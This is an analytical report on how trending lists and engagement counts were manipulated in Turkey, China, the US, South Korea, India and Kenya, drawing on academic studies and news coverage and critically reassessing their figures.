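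To estimate how often the attacks failed, the researchers ran their classifier on hashtags that had not trended. They found 1,085 attacked hashtags that did not trend that day or the next, compared with 21,030 that did, and put the success rate at 94.8%. Some of the failed hashtags contained phone numbers or obscenities, which Twitter's filters probably blocked. Others failed because of sellers' mistakes. One seller tried to promote "Ağaç Bayramı" (tree festival), but only "Ağaç" (tree) trended, and another entered the same hashtag twice in a row.

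The true success rate is probably lower, because the classifier misses weak attacks. An attack of 400 posts would put an average of four into a 1% sample, but it would put in fewer than four about 43% of the time. An attack of 200 posts would put in fewer than four about 86% of the time. If small attacks fail more often than large ones, most of the failures are missing from the estimate.

Small attacks can succeed too, so the count of false trends is also too low. Elmas describes how 200 accounts posted a slogan within the same minute in February 2023, accusing Elon Musk of ruining Twitter. The slogan reached first place in Turkey and eighth worldwide.

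### The misquoted 47%

The best-known finding is that sellers were behind nearly half of Turkey's trends, but this is true only of the top five places in the summer of 2019. The share depends heavily on how much of the list one counts:

| Part of the list | Period | Average attacked share | Highest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, top 5 | June to September 2019 | 47.5% | 68.4% |
| Turkey, top 10 | June to September 2019 | 26.7% | Not given |
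| Turkey, top 50 | June 2015 to September 2019 | 6.6% | Not given |
| World, top 5 | June to September 2019 | 13.7% | 31.6% |
| World, top 10 | June to September 2019 | 19.7% | 37.9% |

The share falls so steeply in Turkey because sellers aimed for the top, where users would see the keyword without opening the full list. Each percentage is a share of the different keywords that reached that part of the list during a day, not of the entries shown at any given moment. The summer was also unusual because Istanbul reran its mayoral election on 23 June, and the 68.4% peak came four days before the vote.

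The mistake goes back to the university's own press release, EPFL's *Mass scale manipulation of Twitter Trends discovered* (2021), in which Elmas gives the figure as 47% of "local trends in Turkey" without mentioning the top five. The Next Web's *How hackers have manipulated Twitter’s trending algorithm for years* (2021) repeated the error. Daily Sabah (2021), a Turkish newspaper, changed the numbers to half of the topics that enter Turkey's list and a quarter of all global trends. A story by Donmez for the Anadolu news agency also misstated the global figure, as if 20% of Turkey's false trends had made up the worldwide list.

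Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues correctly labelled the figure as 47% of the top five trends in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attack* (2021), the slides for their conference talk. *Lateral Astroturfing Attacks on Twitter Trending Topics* (2019), an early version of the paper, used a broader measure and put the share at at least 10% of daily trends between February and June 2019.

These figures are all lower limits, and the 6.6% is probably the furthest below the true value. Many trends left too few posts in the 1% sample for the decision tree to classify, and those count as unattacked. About a fifth of the hand-labelled trends from 2017 onwards were attacked, though the hand-labelled trends may not have been typical of the full list.

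The 47% figure is out of date as well as misquoted, because the share of the top five trends that were fake changed considerably afterwards. Elmas found that it fell to 21% in 2020, averaged 30% from January to November 2021 and dropped to 10% in March 2022, with Twitter's removal of accounts as one likely cause of the falls. By early April 2023, a month before Turkey's general election, it ranged from 9% at weekends to 35% on other days.

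The researchers looked for the same pattern in other countries in 2019 and found no convincing case. They did find misspelled television titles such as #GamesOfThrones, which many viewers had apparently mistyped and then deleted. By 2023 Elmas had observed attacks in Brazil and the United States, although Turkey was still the main target.

### Hijacked accounts

In March 2019 the researchers examined 1,031 of the attacking accounts that were still in use and could sort 947 of them into three types. Of these, 304 looked abandoned because their profiles showed no recent posts, but they were still posting and deleting filler. Another 157 only reposted other users. The remaining 486 seemed to belong to real people, who wrote sensible original posts and held conversations.

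The researchers suspect that most or all of this last group were hijacked. Their best evidence is that the accounts' deleted posts contradicted the ones left online. Among the human-looking accounts, 104 had used an opposition candidate's slogan, "Everything will be great", in posts that stayed up. In this otherwise pro-opposition group, 43 accounts had also posted and deleted the hashtag "We love Erdoğan", in praise of the president. Their most common deleted hashtags advertised follower schemes and trend services.

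The researchers also contacted 13 owners outside Twitter, and each confirmed that someone else partly controlled the account. Some owners had not known. Others knew but felt helpless, or did not think it mattered much because the attackers only promoted trends and quickly deleted the posts. In these cases, deletion hid the attack from the public and also protected the seller's supply of accounts.

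The human-looking group made up 47% of the sample, but the share of all 108,682 accounts that sellers had hijacked may be lower. The sample left out accounts that Twitter had already removed, and a real person's account is likely to survive longer than an invented one. By July 2020, 44.9% of all the accounts were no longer on Twitter.

The mix may also have changed since. In his larger collection of about 213,000 accounts, Elmas found that 87% of those still on the platform had taken part in an attack at least a month after the last post visible on their profile. This makes it less likely that their owners were using them every day. Of the accounts that Twitter had not suspended, 65% first joined an attack more than a year after they were created. Sellers may have been registering accounts in bulk and letting them age to get past filters on new accounts.

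Twitter's own investigation supports the finding that some accounts were hijacked. In June 2020 the company removed 7,340 accounts that it attributed to the youth wing of the AKP, Turkey's ruling party. In its announcement, which the Australian think tank ASPI reproduces, Twitter said the network included hijacked accounts of organisations critical of President Erdoğan. Grossman, Akis and colleagues (2020), in *Political Retweet Rings and Compromised Accounts*, found that one of these apparently belonged to a human rights group.

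The EPFL researchers compared the removed accounts with their own data and found 77 that had posted filler. Judging by the posts left online, only five of these supported the government. Eight openly opposed it, 25 only promoted hashtags about policy reforms, and the rest seemed apolitical. The overlap shows that an account's political leaning is a poor guide to who was using it, but it covers only about 1% of the accounts Twitter removed, so it does not show that the youth wing ran the trade in fake trends.

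### Who paid, and who sold

Turkish sellers presented themselves as social media agencies. Anyone could find them through a Google search for trend services, and they also advertised through false trends of their own. To find out who their customers were, the researchers sorted all 6,566 attacked keywords from 2019 by what each one promoted:

| Type of keyword | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
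| Illicit advertising | 2,131 | 32% | Betting sites (1,421), follower schemes and trend services (259) |
| Appeals to the government | 1,219 | 19% | Requests for jobs (730), pardons for prisoners (157) |
| Politics | 802 | 12% | Slogans for and against parties and candidates |
| Religious cults | 592 | 9% | Followers of Adnan Oktar (474) |
| Boycotts | 92 | 1% | Calls to avoid certain shops |
| Miscellaneous | 1,730 | 26% | Television programmes, personal names, marriage proposals |

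Betting sites accounted for more than a fifth of the keywords. Advertisers often promoted the same business again under a slightly different keyword, which makes sense if the algorithm favours new terms. The public usually ignored these trends. The advertised business's account was the first, and in some cases the only one, to use the keyword in a post that stayed up, so users who clicked on the trend saw its advertisement.

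Other customers wanted to appear popular or trustworthy. ÇiftlikBank, a Ponzi scheme that posed as a farming company, used 29 attacks to promote itself with slogans such as "ÇiftlikBank is one year old". When people became suspicious, it bought a trend declaring trust in the company. Its head fled in March 2018 with $129 million. Istanbul's taxi drivers campaigned against Uber in the same way, and Uber's supporters answered with false trends in its favour. Some keywords spread hatred, including a call for Syrians to get out.

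Many of the appeals read more like petitions than political propaganda. One hashtag asked for jobs for 5,000 food engineers, and the same campaign appeared among the accounts that Twitter removed in 2020. Grossman and colleagues thought the ruling party might have encouraged such appeals to make planned reforms look like a response to public demand, but they allowed that somebody else could have organised them. The EPFL data fit the second explanation better, because the government strongly opposed some of the demands. A profession that wanted attention for its demands could have paid for the trend itself.

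Political keywords favoured the government by more than three to one. There were 348 supporting the AKP and 124 against the opposition, compared with 118 supporting the main opposition party, the CHP, and its candidates, and 20 against the AKP. But the two sides often used the same sellers. To show this, the researchers linked any two accounts that had taken part in the same attack in 2019, dropped accounts that had attacked only once, and used a standard algorithm to divide the remaining 21,187 into six groups that regularly attacked together.

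One group of 4,845 accounts promoted 80 trends in favour of the CHP and 80 in favour of the AKP. Another, with 4,719 accounts, promoted 40% of the pro-AKP trends but also 15 for the CHP. Party activists would be unlikely to promote a rival, so the groups were probably run by independent sellers who worked for whoever paid. The group of 4,845 accounts also produced most of the advertisements for follower schemes and trend services, and it was central to the network. The researchers infer that its owner supplied accounts and trends to the other sellers. Four of the six groups were still attacking in September 2019, so the researchers conclude that at most four sellers were active then.

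Sellers put the keyword on the trending list and left the visible campaign to the client and any real users who joined in. About 147,000 accounts posted about the false trends without deleting their posts, and only 817 of these belonged to the sellers.

The researchers had no invoices or customer lists, so they inferred each client from the keyword. This works well for a betting site, which has an obvious interest in promoting its own name. The inference is less certain for a political slogan, because the buyer could be the party, a wealthy supporter or an opponent hoping to embarrass the party.

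## Reposts and view counts inflated by small groups of accounts

The sellers in Turkey made a keyword frequent for a few minutes and then deleted the posts. Other manipulators inflate the repost, like or view counts of a single post. Readers can take high counts as a sign that many other people care about the post, and the platform may also use the counts to decide which posts to rank highly.

In 2011, Weibo's trending list still ranked keywords by raw frequency. Each repost displayed the original message and repeated its keywords, so inflating a message's repost count could also make those keywords trend.

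### Reposts that came too early

In *Dynamics of Trends and Attention in Chinese Social Media*, Yu, Asur and Huberman (2013) tracked Weibo's hourly list of 50 keywords for 30 days in June and July 2011. They collected the posts containing each keyword from the hour it entered the list until it dropped off. This gave them 811 topics with 574,382 posts from 463,231 users. Reposts made up 65% of the posts, compared with about 35% on Twitter.

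*What Trends in Chinese Social Media*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Yu, Asur and Huberman, 2011), attributed Weibo's trends almost entirely to users reposting jokes, images and videos. One account that collected jokes appeared in 121 trending topics, and its 438 posts drew about 3.7 million reposts. The later paper examined the accounts that did the reposting.

Its argument begins with how a topic normally grows. Yu and colleagues divided each topic's time on the list into ten-minute intervals and kept a running total of posts, *N*. They then divided the total at a late interval *i* by the total at an early interval *j*:

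$$C = \frac{N(t_i)}{N(t_j)}$$

With *i* = 10 and *j* = 2, *C* is the total after 100 minutes divided by the total after 20 minutes. If people mostly learn of a topic from earlier posts, each interval multiplies the running total by some growth factor *g*, which shrinks towards 1 as the novelty wears off. *C* is the product of these factors, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log C = \log g_{j+1} + \log g_{j+2} + \dots + \log g_i$$

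A sum of many varying terms tends towards a bell curve, so *C* should follow a log-normal distribution across many topics, with mostly modest values and a few very large ones. An earlier study had found this pattern on Twitter. Original posts on Weibo also fitted it, but reposts did not, because too many topics had low values of *C*.

Suppose a topic has 100 reposts after 20 minutes and 400 after 100 minutes, so that *C*, the later total divided by the earlier one, is 4. If someone adds 1,000 false reposts at the start, the totals become 1,100 and 1,400, and *C* falls to about 1.3. A low value is a sign of an early burst of reposts, but not proof of fraud, since a joke page with many followers could get most of its reposts in the first few minutes without any false ones.

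Yu and colleagues therefore checked the accounts themselves. Of the 40 that had reposted most, 37 no longer existed. They then calculated a repost ratio for each account, which is its number of reposts divided by the number of different users it had reposted. Someone who reposts 20 people once each has a ratio of 1. The ten accounts with the highest ratios had each reposted a single user, between 44 and 134 times. A program visited the accounts' profiles to see which ones were still there:

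| Repost ratio | Accounts no longer accessible |
|---|---|
| 30 or more | 88% |
| 20 to 29 | 63% |
| 11 to 19 | 84% |
| 5 to 10 | 70% to 88% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 1 | 8% |

According to Weibo's help page, administrators would delete an illegal or sensitive post but leave the account active. Yu and colleagues therefore reasoned that an account that had disappeared had probably been spamming. They found 4,985 such accounts, 1.08% of the users in the sample, and called them suspected spam accounts. They then removed all the reposts associated with these accounts, which numbered 182,429, or 49% of the total. The values of *C* for the remaining reposts fitted a log-normal distribution.

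### What the 49% measures

The 182,429 reposts include both those that the suspected accounts made and those that other users made of the suspected accounts' posts. The paper describes these accounts, which were 1% of users, as "responsible" for half of the reposts, but it does not give separate figures for the two kinds, so it is unclear how many the accounts made themselves.

The suspected accounts probably did not make all the reposts in the 49%. To do so, they would have had to average about 37 reposts each. Accounts that kept to one source are unlikely to have averaged that many, because the tenth-highest repost ratio in the whole sample was only 44. Either the accounts spread their reposts over many sources, or a good part of the 49% came from other people, some of whom may have been ordinary users who liked a joke.

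The label "suspected" is also a problem because it means only that the account had disappeared. Weibo may not have followed its help page strictly, and a heavily censored platform has other reasons to close an account. Spamming is a convincing explanation for accounts with a ratio of 5 or more, most of which were gone. But 8% of accounts with a ratio of 1 had also disappeared, and spamming is a less convincing explanation for these because they had never reposted the same user twice. The average reposter in the sample made only two reposts, so most ratios must have been low, and many of the 4,985 may have had low ratios too.

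The numbers also don't quite match. At least 4% of the accounts were missing at every ratio in the table, which would be about 7,500 or more of the 187,130 users who reposted anything, well above 4,985. The table may cover only some of the accounts.

Yu and colleagues also inspected 100 accounts with high ratios that still existed, and judged that 95 were clearly spamming. These accounts reposted the same message in short bursts with long breaks between them, often adding comments that made no sense. The other five belonged to fans supporting a favourite singer. This is good evidence that a high ratio indicates spam, but it does not test whether deleted accounts were spammers, since none of the 100 had been deleted. The result also means that the list of suspects missed the spammers Weibo had not yet caught.

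The return to a log-normal shape is better evidence. The researchers chose the suspect accounts because they no longer existed, without looking at when they had posted, so removing them would not necessarily have corrected the timing. But the researchers did not try removing the same number of reposts from other busy accounts, which might also have smoothed the curve.

The paper's boldest claim is that many of the trends were themselves artificial, because 98% of the trending keywords appeared in posts that suspected accounts had reposted. A single repost was enough for a keyword to count. The average topic had about 459 reposts. If suspected accounts had made just 1% of all reposts, scattered at random, the chance that a topic of that size contained at least one would be

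$$1 - 0.99^{459} \approx 0.99$$

One would therefore expect a figure of about 98% even if the suspected accounts had no effect on which topics trended. The same objection applies to the finding that these accounts had reposted 68% of the users who received any reposts.

For some users, at least half of the accounts that reposted them were suspected spammers. These users were mainly celebrities, reality show contestants, companies, and accounts that posted advertisements. Yu and colleagues suspected these users of hiring the spammers, though a third party could have acted without the users' knowledge.

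Yu and colleagues didn't measure how many people read the inflated posts, and they left the spammers' success to future research. The 189,686 reposts that remained after the removal include some by spammers it missed, so they are not a count of genuine reposts. The sample also doesn't match Weibo's own counters, which showed 1,194,999 reposts for 37 posts by a single fashion magazine, more than three times the number in the whole sample. The study makes a good case that accounts reposted in bulk to push messages onto the list, but it can't establish how many of the 811 trends were false.

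### A hundred million reposts for a pop song

The practice of the five fans in that sample later grew much larger. In August 2018, the Chinese singer Cai Xukun posted a music video on Weibo. Cao reports in *Loyal fans of Chinese celebrities left out of pocket* that the post had more than 100 million reposts within ten days, about 20 times as many as the most reposted message on Twitter. Cai had about 25 million followers, according to Ma (2019) in *China shuts down app blamed for generating 100 million reposts*, so the post had about four reposts for every follower.

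Much of this came from an app called Xingyuan, or "star support", which some reports spell Xinyuan. Weibo limits how often one account can repost a message, and fans were already getting around the limit by hand through *lunbo*, or taking turns to repost. Fans interviewed for Global Times' *Illegal support* (2021) described a "hot" form, in which a fan posts from a main account and reposts from a side account, and a "cold" form, which uses only side accounts. The app automated *lunbo*. A fan paid for credit, linked the idol and a set of accounts, and could then repost in bulk without logging in to Weibo.

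Beijing police arrested the app's developer, Cai Kunmiao, in March 2019. On 31 December 2020, a court in the city's Fengtai district sentenced him to five years in prison for providing programs that intrude on computer systems. According to the court document cited in Deng's *Fake traffic app developer sentenced to five years in prison*, he was also fined 100,000 yuan and lost the 6.3 million yuan he had earned in membership fees. Global Times describes the case as mainland China's first criminal trial over this kind of inflation.

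The document also contains the best evidence of how many people were involved. The developer said that by February 2019 about 170,000 people were using Xingyuan and a smaller app of his, and that they controlled more than 30 million Weibo accounts, or about 176 each. If the same numbers had applied the previous August, reaching 100 million reposts of the video would have taken three or four reposts per account, or about 590 per person.

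*Beijing Police Arrest Suspect in Pop Stars Popularity Scam* (Zhang, 2019) reports that, according to the police, the developer shared one of the singer's posts 100 million times. This figure and the post's total repost count are both round numbers, so the small difference between them does not give the number of reposts that fans or other users made themselves. The police also said he took in 8 million yuan in six months, more than the court found for Xingyuan, which is another reason to treat their figures as approximate.

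The post had far fewer likes and comments than reposts. The Communist Youth League, the youth organisation of China's ruling party, pointed out that it had only about 1 million likes and that most of the reposts came from fan clubs or users without proper usernames, according to Global Times' *Forged digital data platforms estimated to reach 1,000* (2019). Sixth Tone's *Weibo Caps Share, Comment Counts on Influential Users' Posts* (2019) reports that the post also had about 2 million comments, many of them repetitive.

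An account can repost a message many times but like it only once, so the number of likes is closer to a count of accounts. It is still a poor count of people, because the app could produce likes as well as reposts, and many genuine viewers would have watched the video without liking or reposting it. The real audience could have been smaller or larger than 1 million.

The people who ran up the count were fans who paid to take part, unlike the indifferent workers in a water army. One of them, whom Cao calls Lyn, spent thousands of yuan in a year. The false reposts therefore reflected real enthusiasm, but from a group perhaps six hundred times smaller than the count suggested. State media and the Youth League also discussed the number because it was so implausible.

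Weibo acknowledged an "abnormally high volume" of shares on some celebrities' posts in response to a state television report, according to Caixin's *State Media Blasts Fake Likes on Weibo* (2019). By then it had begun to display any total above 1 million as "1 million-plus", which made it pointless for fans to chase a record on the visible counter, though they had other targets. Caixin's *The Fake Engagement Powering China's Internet* (2019) describes fan clubs with their own finance departments and "traffic teams", whose daily work included raising an idol's figures.

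In July 2019, after the police had closed Xingyuan, fans of the older singer Jay Chou set out to push him past Cai Xukun on Weibo's celebrity popularity list, and succeeded on 21 July. The next day, an administrator of Chou's community page said that many of the posts about him did not appear to be genuine. Caixin concluded that sellers of false activity had hijacked a real campaign. In such cases, public interest and false activity both raise the score, and they cannot be separated using the final score alone.

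### Likes that accounts withdraw and repeat

*Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues, 2022) found accounts that repeatedly liked and unliked the same post. Likes should be harder to inflate than reposts, because each account can add only one. Ordinary Twitter data would not have revealed this behavior. The researchers used a paid stream of notices that Twitter sent to companies holding copies of its data, so that they could delete whatever users had deleted. Over 30 days in April and May 2021, the notices recorded about 1.2 billion deleted posts from 11.6 million accounts, as well as withdrawn likes.

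The researchers looked for accounts that had withdrawn a like at least five times from the same post, where the post was later deleted by its author. They set this cautious threshold to exclude people who tap the button by accident, and it excluded 93.5% of the accounts that had withdrawn more than one like from a post. They then linked the remaining accounts to the accounts that had written the posts and kept only clusters of ten or more.

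This left 1,884 accounts. Most clusters were star-shaped, with a central account that posted and deleted, and several around it that kept liking its posts. One central account described itself as being in fashion and advertising and had hundreds of thousands of followers. In another cluster, a post promised users more than 100 followers in 30 minutes for completing some tasks. Twitter had suspended 20.1% of the 1,884 accounts by September 2021.

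Repeatedly liking and unliking a post could not raise its visible total above one like per account, because withdrawing a like lowers the counter again. It would help only if Twitter's ranking algorithm treated each new like as new interest. Torres-Lugo and colleagues thought the practice could manipulate the ranking, but they had no data on where the posts appeared or how many people saw them, so it is unknown whether the method worked. They also did not examine the deleted posts, to protect users' privacy.

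The same notices showed how accounts can get round Twitter's limit of 2,400 posts a day. An account that posts every six seconds reaches the limit after four hours. If it deletes its posts and starts again each time it reaches the limit, it can publish 14,400 posts in a day. The researchers detected this by adding the number of deletions to the change in an account's total number of posts. For example, an account that begins the day with 10,000 posts, deletes 5,000 and ends with 9,000 must have published 4,000.

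Researchers found 1,715 accounts that exceeded the daily posting limit at least once and 120 that did so repeatedly, in some cases posting more than 26,000 times in a day. A few may have had Twitter's permission, as Amazon's customer service account apparently did, and delays in Twitter's data may have produced some false cases. Twitter had suspended only 13 of the 1,715, or 0.76%, compared with 7.3% of accounts that made ten or more deletions on just one day. A handful of accounts could thus produce as many posts as a much larger group, although this would not work on a system that counts accounts instead of posts, as Mastodon's does.

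### Bought views before the 2026 US midterms

View counts are easier to inflate than reposts or likes, because a view leaves no public record of who watched. On 16 October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to raise the view counts on invented stories about celebrities and Democratic candidates before the US midterm elections. According to the extracts in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), AI-made clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and others attacking Democrats began to appear on X in early September. Some urged people to join a campaign under the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals.

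Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, had identified 16 such videos a month earlier and attributed them to a network known as Matryoshka. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) reports that many of the videos carried the CNN logo and told viewers not to vote for Democrats. At least eight posts with the videos appeared on X on 11 and 12 September.

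Antibot4Navalny observed that view counts on the network's posts jumped to about 200,000 in the first hour and then levelled off. One of the posts had probably reached only a few thousand users of X, according to an estimate in the magazine *Mother Jones*. Both figures are second-hand, taken from The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a comparison of news coverage written by language models, and need checking against the original reports.

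The sudden stop resembles the early flurries on Weibo in 2011. A video's count usually keeps growing for a while at a falling rate when people pass it on, but bought views stop once the seller has filled a fixed order. If a count reaches 200,000 after an hour and is barely higher after a day, the ratio of the later count to the earlier one is close to 1, the kind of low value that made Yu and colleagues suspicious. A video might also level off because X's recommendation system stopped showing it, but that would hardly explain several posts stopping near the same round number.

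If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 5,000 people who each watched once, they accounted for 1% to 2.5% of the displayed views. This is a rough estimate, because outsiders have to infer the real audience from signs such as replies and followers. X has records that could show the actual share. The false views could have been cheap, since 200,000 views would cost about €13 at the price NATO StratCom COE paid for views on X in 2025.

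The inflated view counts would probably not have put the hashtag on X's trending list, because X's description of how it calculates trends does not mention views, although Weibo's formula does. They were more likely meant for people who might take a high count as a sign that a video was spreading, including journalists deciding whether to report on it.

This would suit the wider aims that researchers and politicians attributed to the Russian campaigns. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that the operators wanted to create "a sense of chaos and anarchy", according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, write that Russian operations now try to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe.

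View counts are a poor measure of a campaign's success because its operators can buy views. Researchers at Clemson University studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. They tracked whether the stories spread from social media to Google searches. People who search for a story have at least heard of it, and inflating a view count on X does not automatically produce searches.

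## People who post to order: state employees and party volunteers

A campaign can do without bots or bought engagement if enough people will post when an employer or a party tells them to. The two best-documented operations of this kind took place around elections. In 2012, South Korean intelligence agents ran hundreds of sockpuppet accounts, and in 2019, supporters of India's ruling party copied prepared messages into their own accounts. Unlike a water army, neither group was paid per post.

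### South Korean agents in the 2012 election

On 11 December 2012, eight days before South Korea's presidential election, an opposition member of parliament found an agent of the National Intelligence Service (NIS) in an office away from its headquarters. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted over 180 files. Prosecutors still recovered emails in which agents listed account names, passwords, instructions and the agent responsible for each account. The courts accepted part of this material as evidence, and it appears in the published proceedings.

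*Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) compared the accounts on the court's list with ordinary ones. The list is unusually good evidence because it does not depend on anyone's judgement of how a false account behaves. It contains 1,008 names for 716 separate accounts. It is probably incomplete, since prosecutors suspected another 400 accounts whose posts the judge refused to admit. In a stored 10% sample of Twitter posts from June to December 2012, the researchers found about 194,000 posts from 702 of the listed accounts, which implies roughly 1.9 million on the whole platform.

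The agents supported the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye, who won. According to the court records, they met every day to receive their tasks and then went to internet cafés to hide their IP addresses. They reported to a chief officer how many posts they had sent, how many followers they had gained and how many posts by right-wing opinion leaders they had reposted.

Keller and colleagues use principal-agent theory, which economists apply when an employer cannot fully observe a worker's effort, to explain the traces the agents left. A supervisor can count posts quickly but needs time to judge whether an invented person is convincing. The agents therefore had good reason to meet the count but little reason to write anything new. Of their roughly 100,000 original posts in the sample, about 45,000 repeated text posted by another NIS account. More than 85% of these copies appeared within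 a minute of each other, and over half in the same second, because agents used TweetDeck, a program that controls several accounts at once.

The agents also posted mainly during office hours from Monday to Friday, while ordinary users were most active in the evenings and at weekends. Most of the NIS accounts stopped posting after 11 December, just as other users were becoming more active before the vote.

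The operation also used some software besides TweetDeck, since one group of accounts posted news headlines semi-automatically. But a common rule of thumb that treats more than 50 posts a day as a sign of automation would have flagged only 94 of the 702 accounts and missed the other 87%, according to the supplement to Keller and colleagues' study.

The researchers also looked for unlisted accounts that behaved similarly, for example by posting identical text within a minute of a known NIS account. They identified 834 suspects, though their introduction says 921. They estimate that the campaign could have published more than 7 million original posts, including about 6 million from the suspects. Some suspects may have been unrelated news bots. The suspects' most common keyword was "journalist", and most of them stopped posting in October or early November, weeks before the agent was discovered.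 The figure of about 1 million original posts from the accounts on the court's list is more reliable.

The operation achieved little on Twitter. Users reposted the listed accounts about 50,000 times in the sample, but about 40% of those reposts came from other listed accounts. Keller and colleagues call the rest a minuscule share of all reposts. That comparison is a little unfair, because the agents wrote less than 0.2% of all original posts and could hardly have received a large share. Political posts are a better test, because the agents wrote about 2% of the original ones in the sample, but their share of political reposts was also negligible. Ordinary users did not take up the agents' favourite subject, North Korea, or repost the pundits the agents promoted any more often.

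The study did not examine whether any of the agents' topics reached the trending list. Their routine was poorly suited to making topics trend, since their 1.9 million posts over seven months, about 9,000 a day, were spread over many subjects and most of the working day. The case shows that people can run false accounts on a large scale without much automation. The evidence that they can also make a topic trend comes from India.

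### Trend alerts in the 2019 Indian election

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), led by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, won India's general election in the spring of 2019. Before the vote, Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined 664 public WhatsApp groups that supported the party or Modi, with almost 50,000 members in total, for their paper *Trend Alert* (2021). They searched for messages that named a hashtag and linked to a shared Google document, and found 75 campaigns.

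Each campaign began with a "trend alert", a message that gave members a hashtag, a date and a time. The alert linked to a "tweet bank", a document with an average of 60 posts for members to copy. Most of the posts praised the government's record or attacked the rival Congress party. The researchers found no hate speech against minorities in the documents and no sign that anyone paid the participants.

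One alert went to a group of 250 members three weeks before the election, with a request to post #ModiMeinHaiDum at 9 a.m. on 19 March and a link to 100 prepared posts. The hashtag means that Modi is strong and committed.

| Time | Progress of #ModiMeinHaiDum |
|---|---|
| 7:47 | A member of the BJP's social media department in Himachal Pradesh posts the first text from the document |
| 8:50 | The number of posts begins to climb |
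| 9:05 | 68 users have posted almost 500 of the prepared texts, or about seven each |
| 9:30 | The hashtag has 4,800 posts and is trending across India |
| 17:00 | It leaves the trending list after about eight hours |
| End of day | The hashtag has 46,000 posts, and 416 users have posted prepared texts |

The campaign included more people than the 416 users, and some of the other posts were not organic. The researchers' matching would miss supporters who thoroughly rewrote a text or only reposted. Across all 75 campaigns, the researchers matched 82,200 original posts to the prepared texts, an average of about 1,100 per campaign. The hashtags that trended gathered an average of 42,400 posts each. Prepared texts therefore made up only 2% or 3% of the total, and nobody outside the campaign can tell how much of the rest came from people who had seen the alert.

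It is therefore unclear whether #ModiMeinHaiDum was a false trend in the strict sense. The alert clearly started it, but by 9:30 the activity included reposts and probably posts by supporters who had seen the hashtag in their timelines. Most of the campaigns entered the trending list after about 5,000 posts in 30 minutes, far more than the few hundred that could be enough in Turkey, so a small core needed others to join in quickly.

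Most of the campaigns succeeded, but the published counts differ. Jakesch and colleagues write that 69 of the 75 hashtags (92%) trended across India, and Hendrix (2021) repeats that number in *Researchers detail manipulation of Twitter in 2019 Indian election*. Schlessinger and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier study, later gave 62 of 75 (83%) for the same collection of campaigns. Neither paper explains the difference. Most likely, the lower count includes only hashtags that trended on the day of the campaign, while the higher count also includes those that trended on another day.

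Both rates are more reliable than most estimates of this kind because the researchers found the campaigns through the calls to action rather than the trending list, so they were as likely to find failed campaigns as successful ones. The rates do not show how many of the hashtags would have trended without an alert, though a new slogan would have had little chance.

Other media covered 32 of the 75 campaigns, which extended their reach. Jakesch and colleagues also looked for other hashtags in which more than 20% of the original posts repeated each other. All 75 known campaigns met this threshold, but almost none of the Indian city hashtags used for comparison did. The researchers found 1,131 more hashtags that met it, or 624 with a stricter threshold of 35%. The number rose before elections and fell afterwards. These counts include hashtags that people probably pushed together, whether or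 not they trended.

### How voluntary the Indian campaigns were

The BJP's role is well established. For 42 of the 75 campaigns, users could post the same texts through the volunteer section of Modi's official app. Of the 50 accounts that took part in more than ten campaigns, 16 described themselves as members of the party's social media department, known as the IT cell, and six belonged to prominent BJP politicians.

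Most participants joined only one or two campaigns. Jakesch and colleagues infer from this that they were genuine supporters, because paid workers and bots would probably have taken part more often. According to Quartz's *Is the BJP losing its grip on Indian Twitter*, Shivam Shankar Singh, a former member of the BJP's data team, said that IT cell employees often posted the prepared texts from 50 to 100 accounts each, many of them bots. This weakens that inference, because an employee with that many accounts could use different ones each day, and each would look like an occasional volunteer. At that rate, five to nine employees could have supplied all 416 accounts in the #ModiMeinHaiDum campaign.

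There is no evidence that they did, and Singh had left the party over its use of propaganda, so he was not a neutral witness. But other campaigns for Modi at the time did rely on a few very busy accounts. DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* analysed #TNwelcomesModi, a hashtag from early 2019, and found that 50 accounts had produced 61.2% of the posts, some at rates too high for a person to sustain. Most of the volunteers were probably real, with an unknown number of extra accounts among them.

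The method predates 2019, and more than one party has used it. BuzzFeed News' *Here’s How People In India Are Manipulating Twitter Trends* traced at least ten top-ten hashtags to prepared texts over two months in 2017, including one that critics of the BJP used. Jakesch and colleagues found similar alerts in Congress party WhatsApp groups.

### A paid network in Kenya

Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025) describes a more recent case, in which people were paid to post in response to youth-led protests in Kenya in 2024 and 2025. A man whom the organisation calls John said he belonged to a network of about 20 people who earned 25,000 to 50,000 shillings ($190 to $390) a day for promoting pro-government messages. They aimed to get these messages into the country's top daily trends on X. When protesters calling for President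 William Ruto to leave office made #RutoMustGo popular, the network responded with #RutoMustGoOn.

If each member earned that rate, a day's work cost between $3,800 and $7,800. Two web shops charged $27 per 1,000 reposts on X in 2026, so the lower sum would buy about 140,000 reposts. But the client may have been paying for people who could make up replies to a protest slogan during the protest, which a repost order cannot provide.

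John also claimed to have a part in most of what trends in Kenya. He sells this service, so he has a reason to exaggerate, but Amnesty International's own analysis found networks that posted identical messages in bulk. Kenya's interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, replied that the government does not sanction harassment or violence, but he did not address the question of payment.

### Where legitimate mobilisation ends

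Few people would defend what the South Korean agents did, but the Indian volunteers are harder to judge, because party supporters have long repeated slogans and a person who copies a sentence may believe it. Karthik Srinivasan, who led the social media arm of the advertising firm Ogilvy in India, told BuzzFeed News that, ethics aside, such campaigns were "marketing 101". He saw them as just a clever use of Twitter's own tools.

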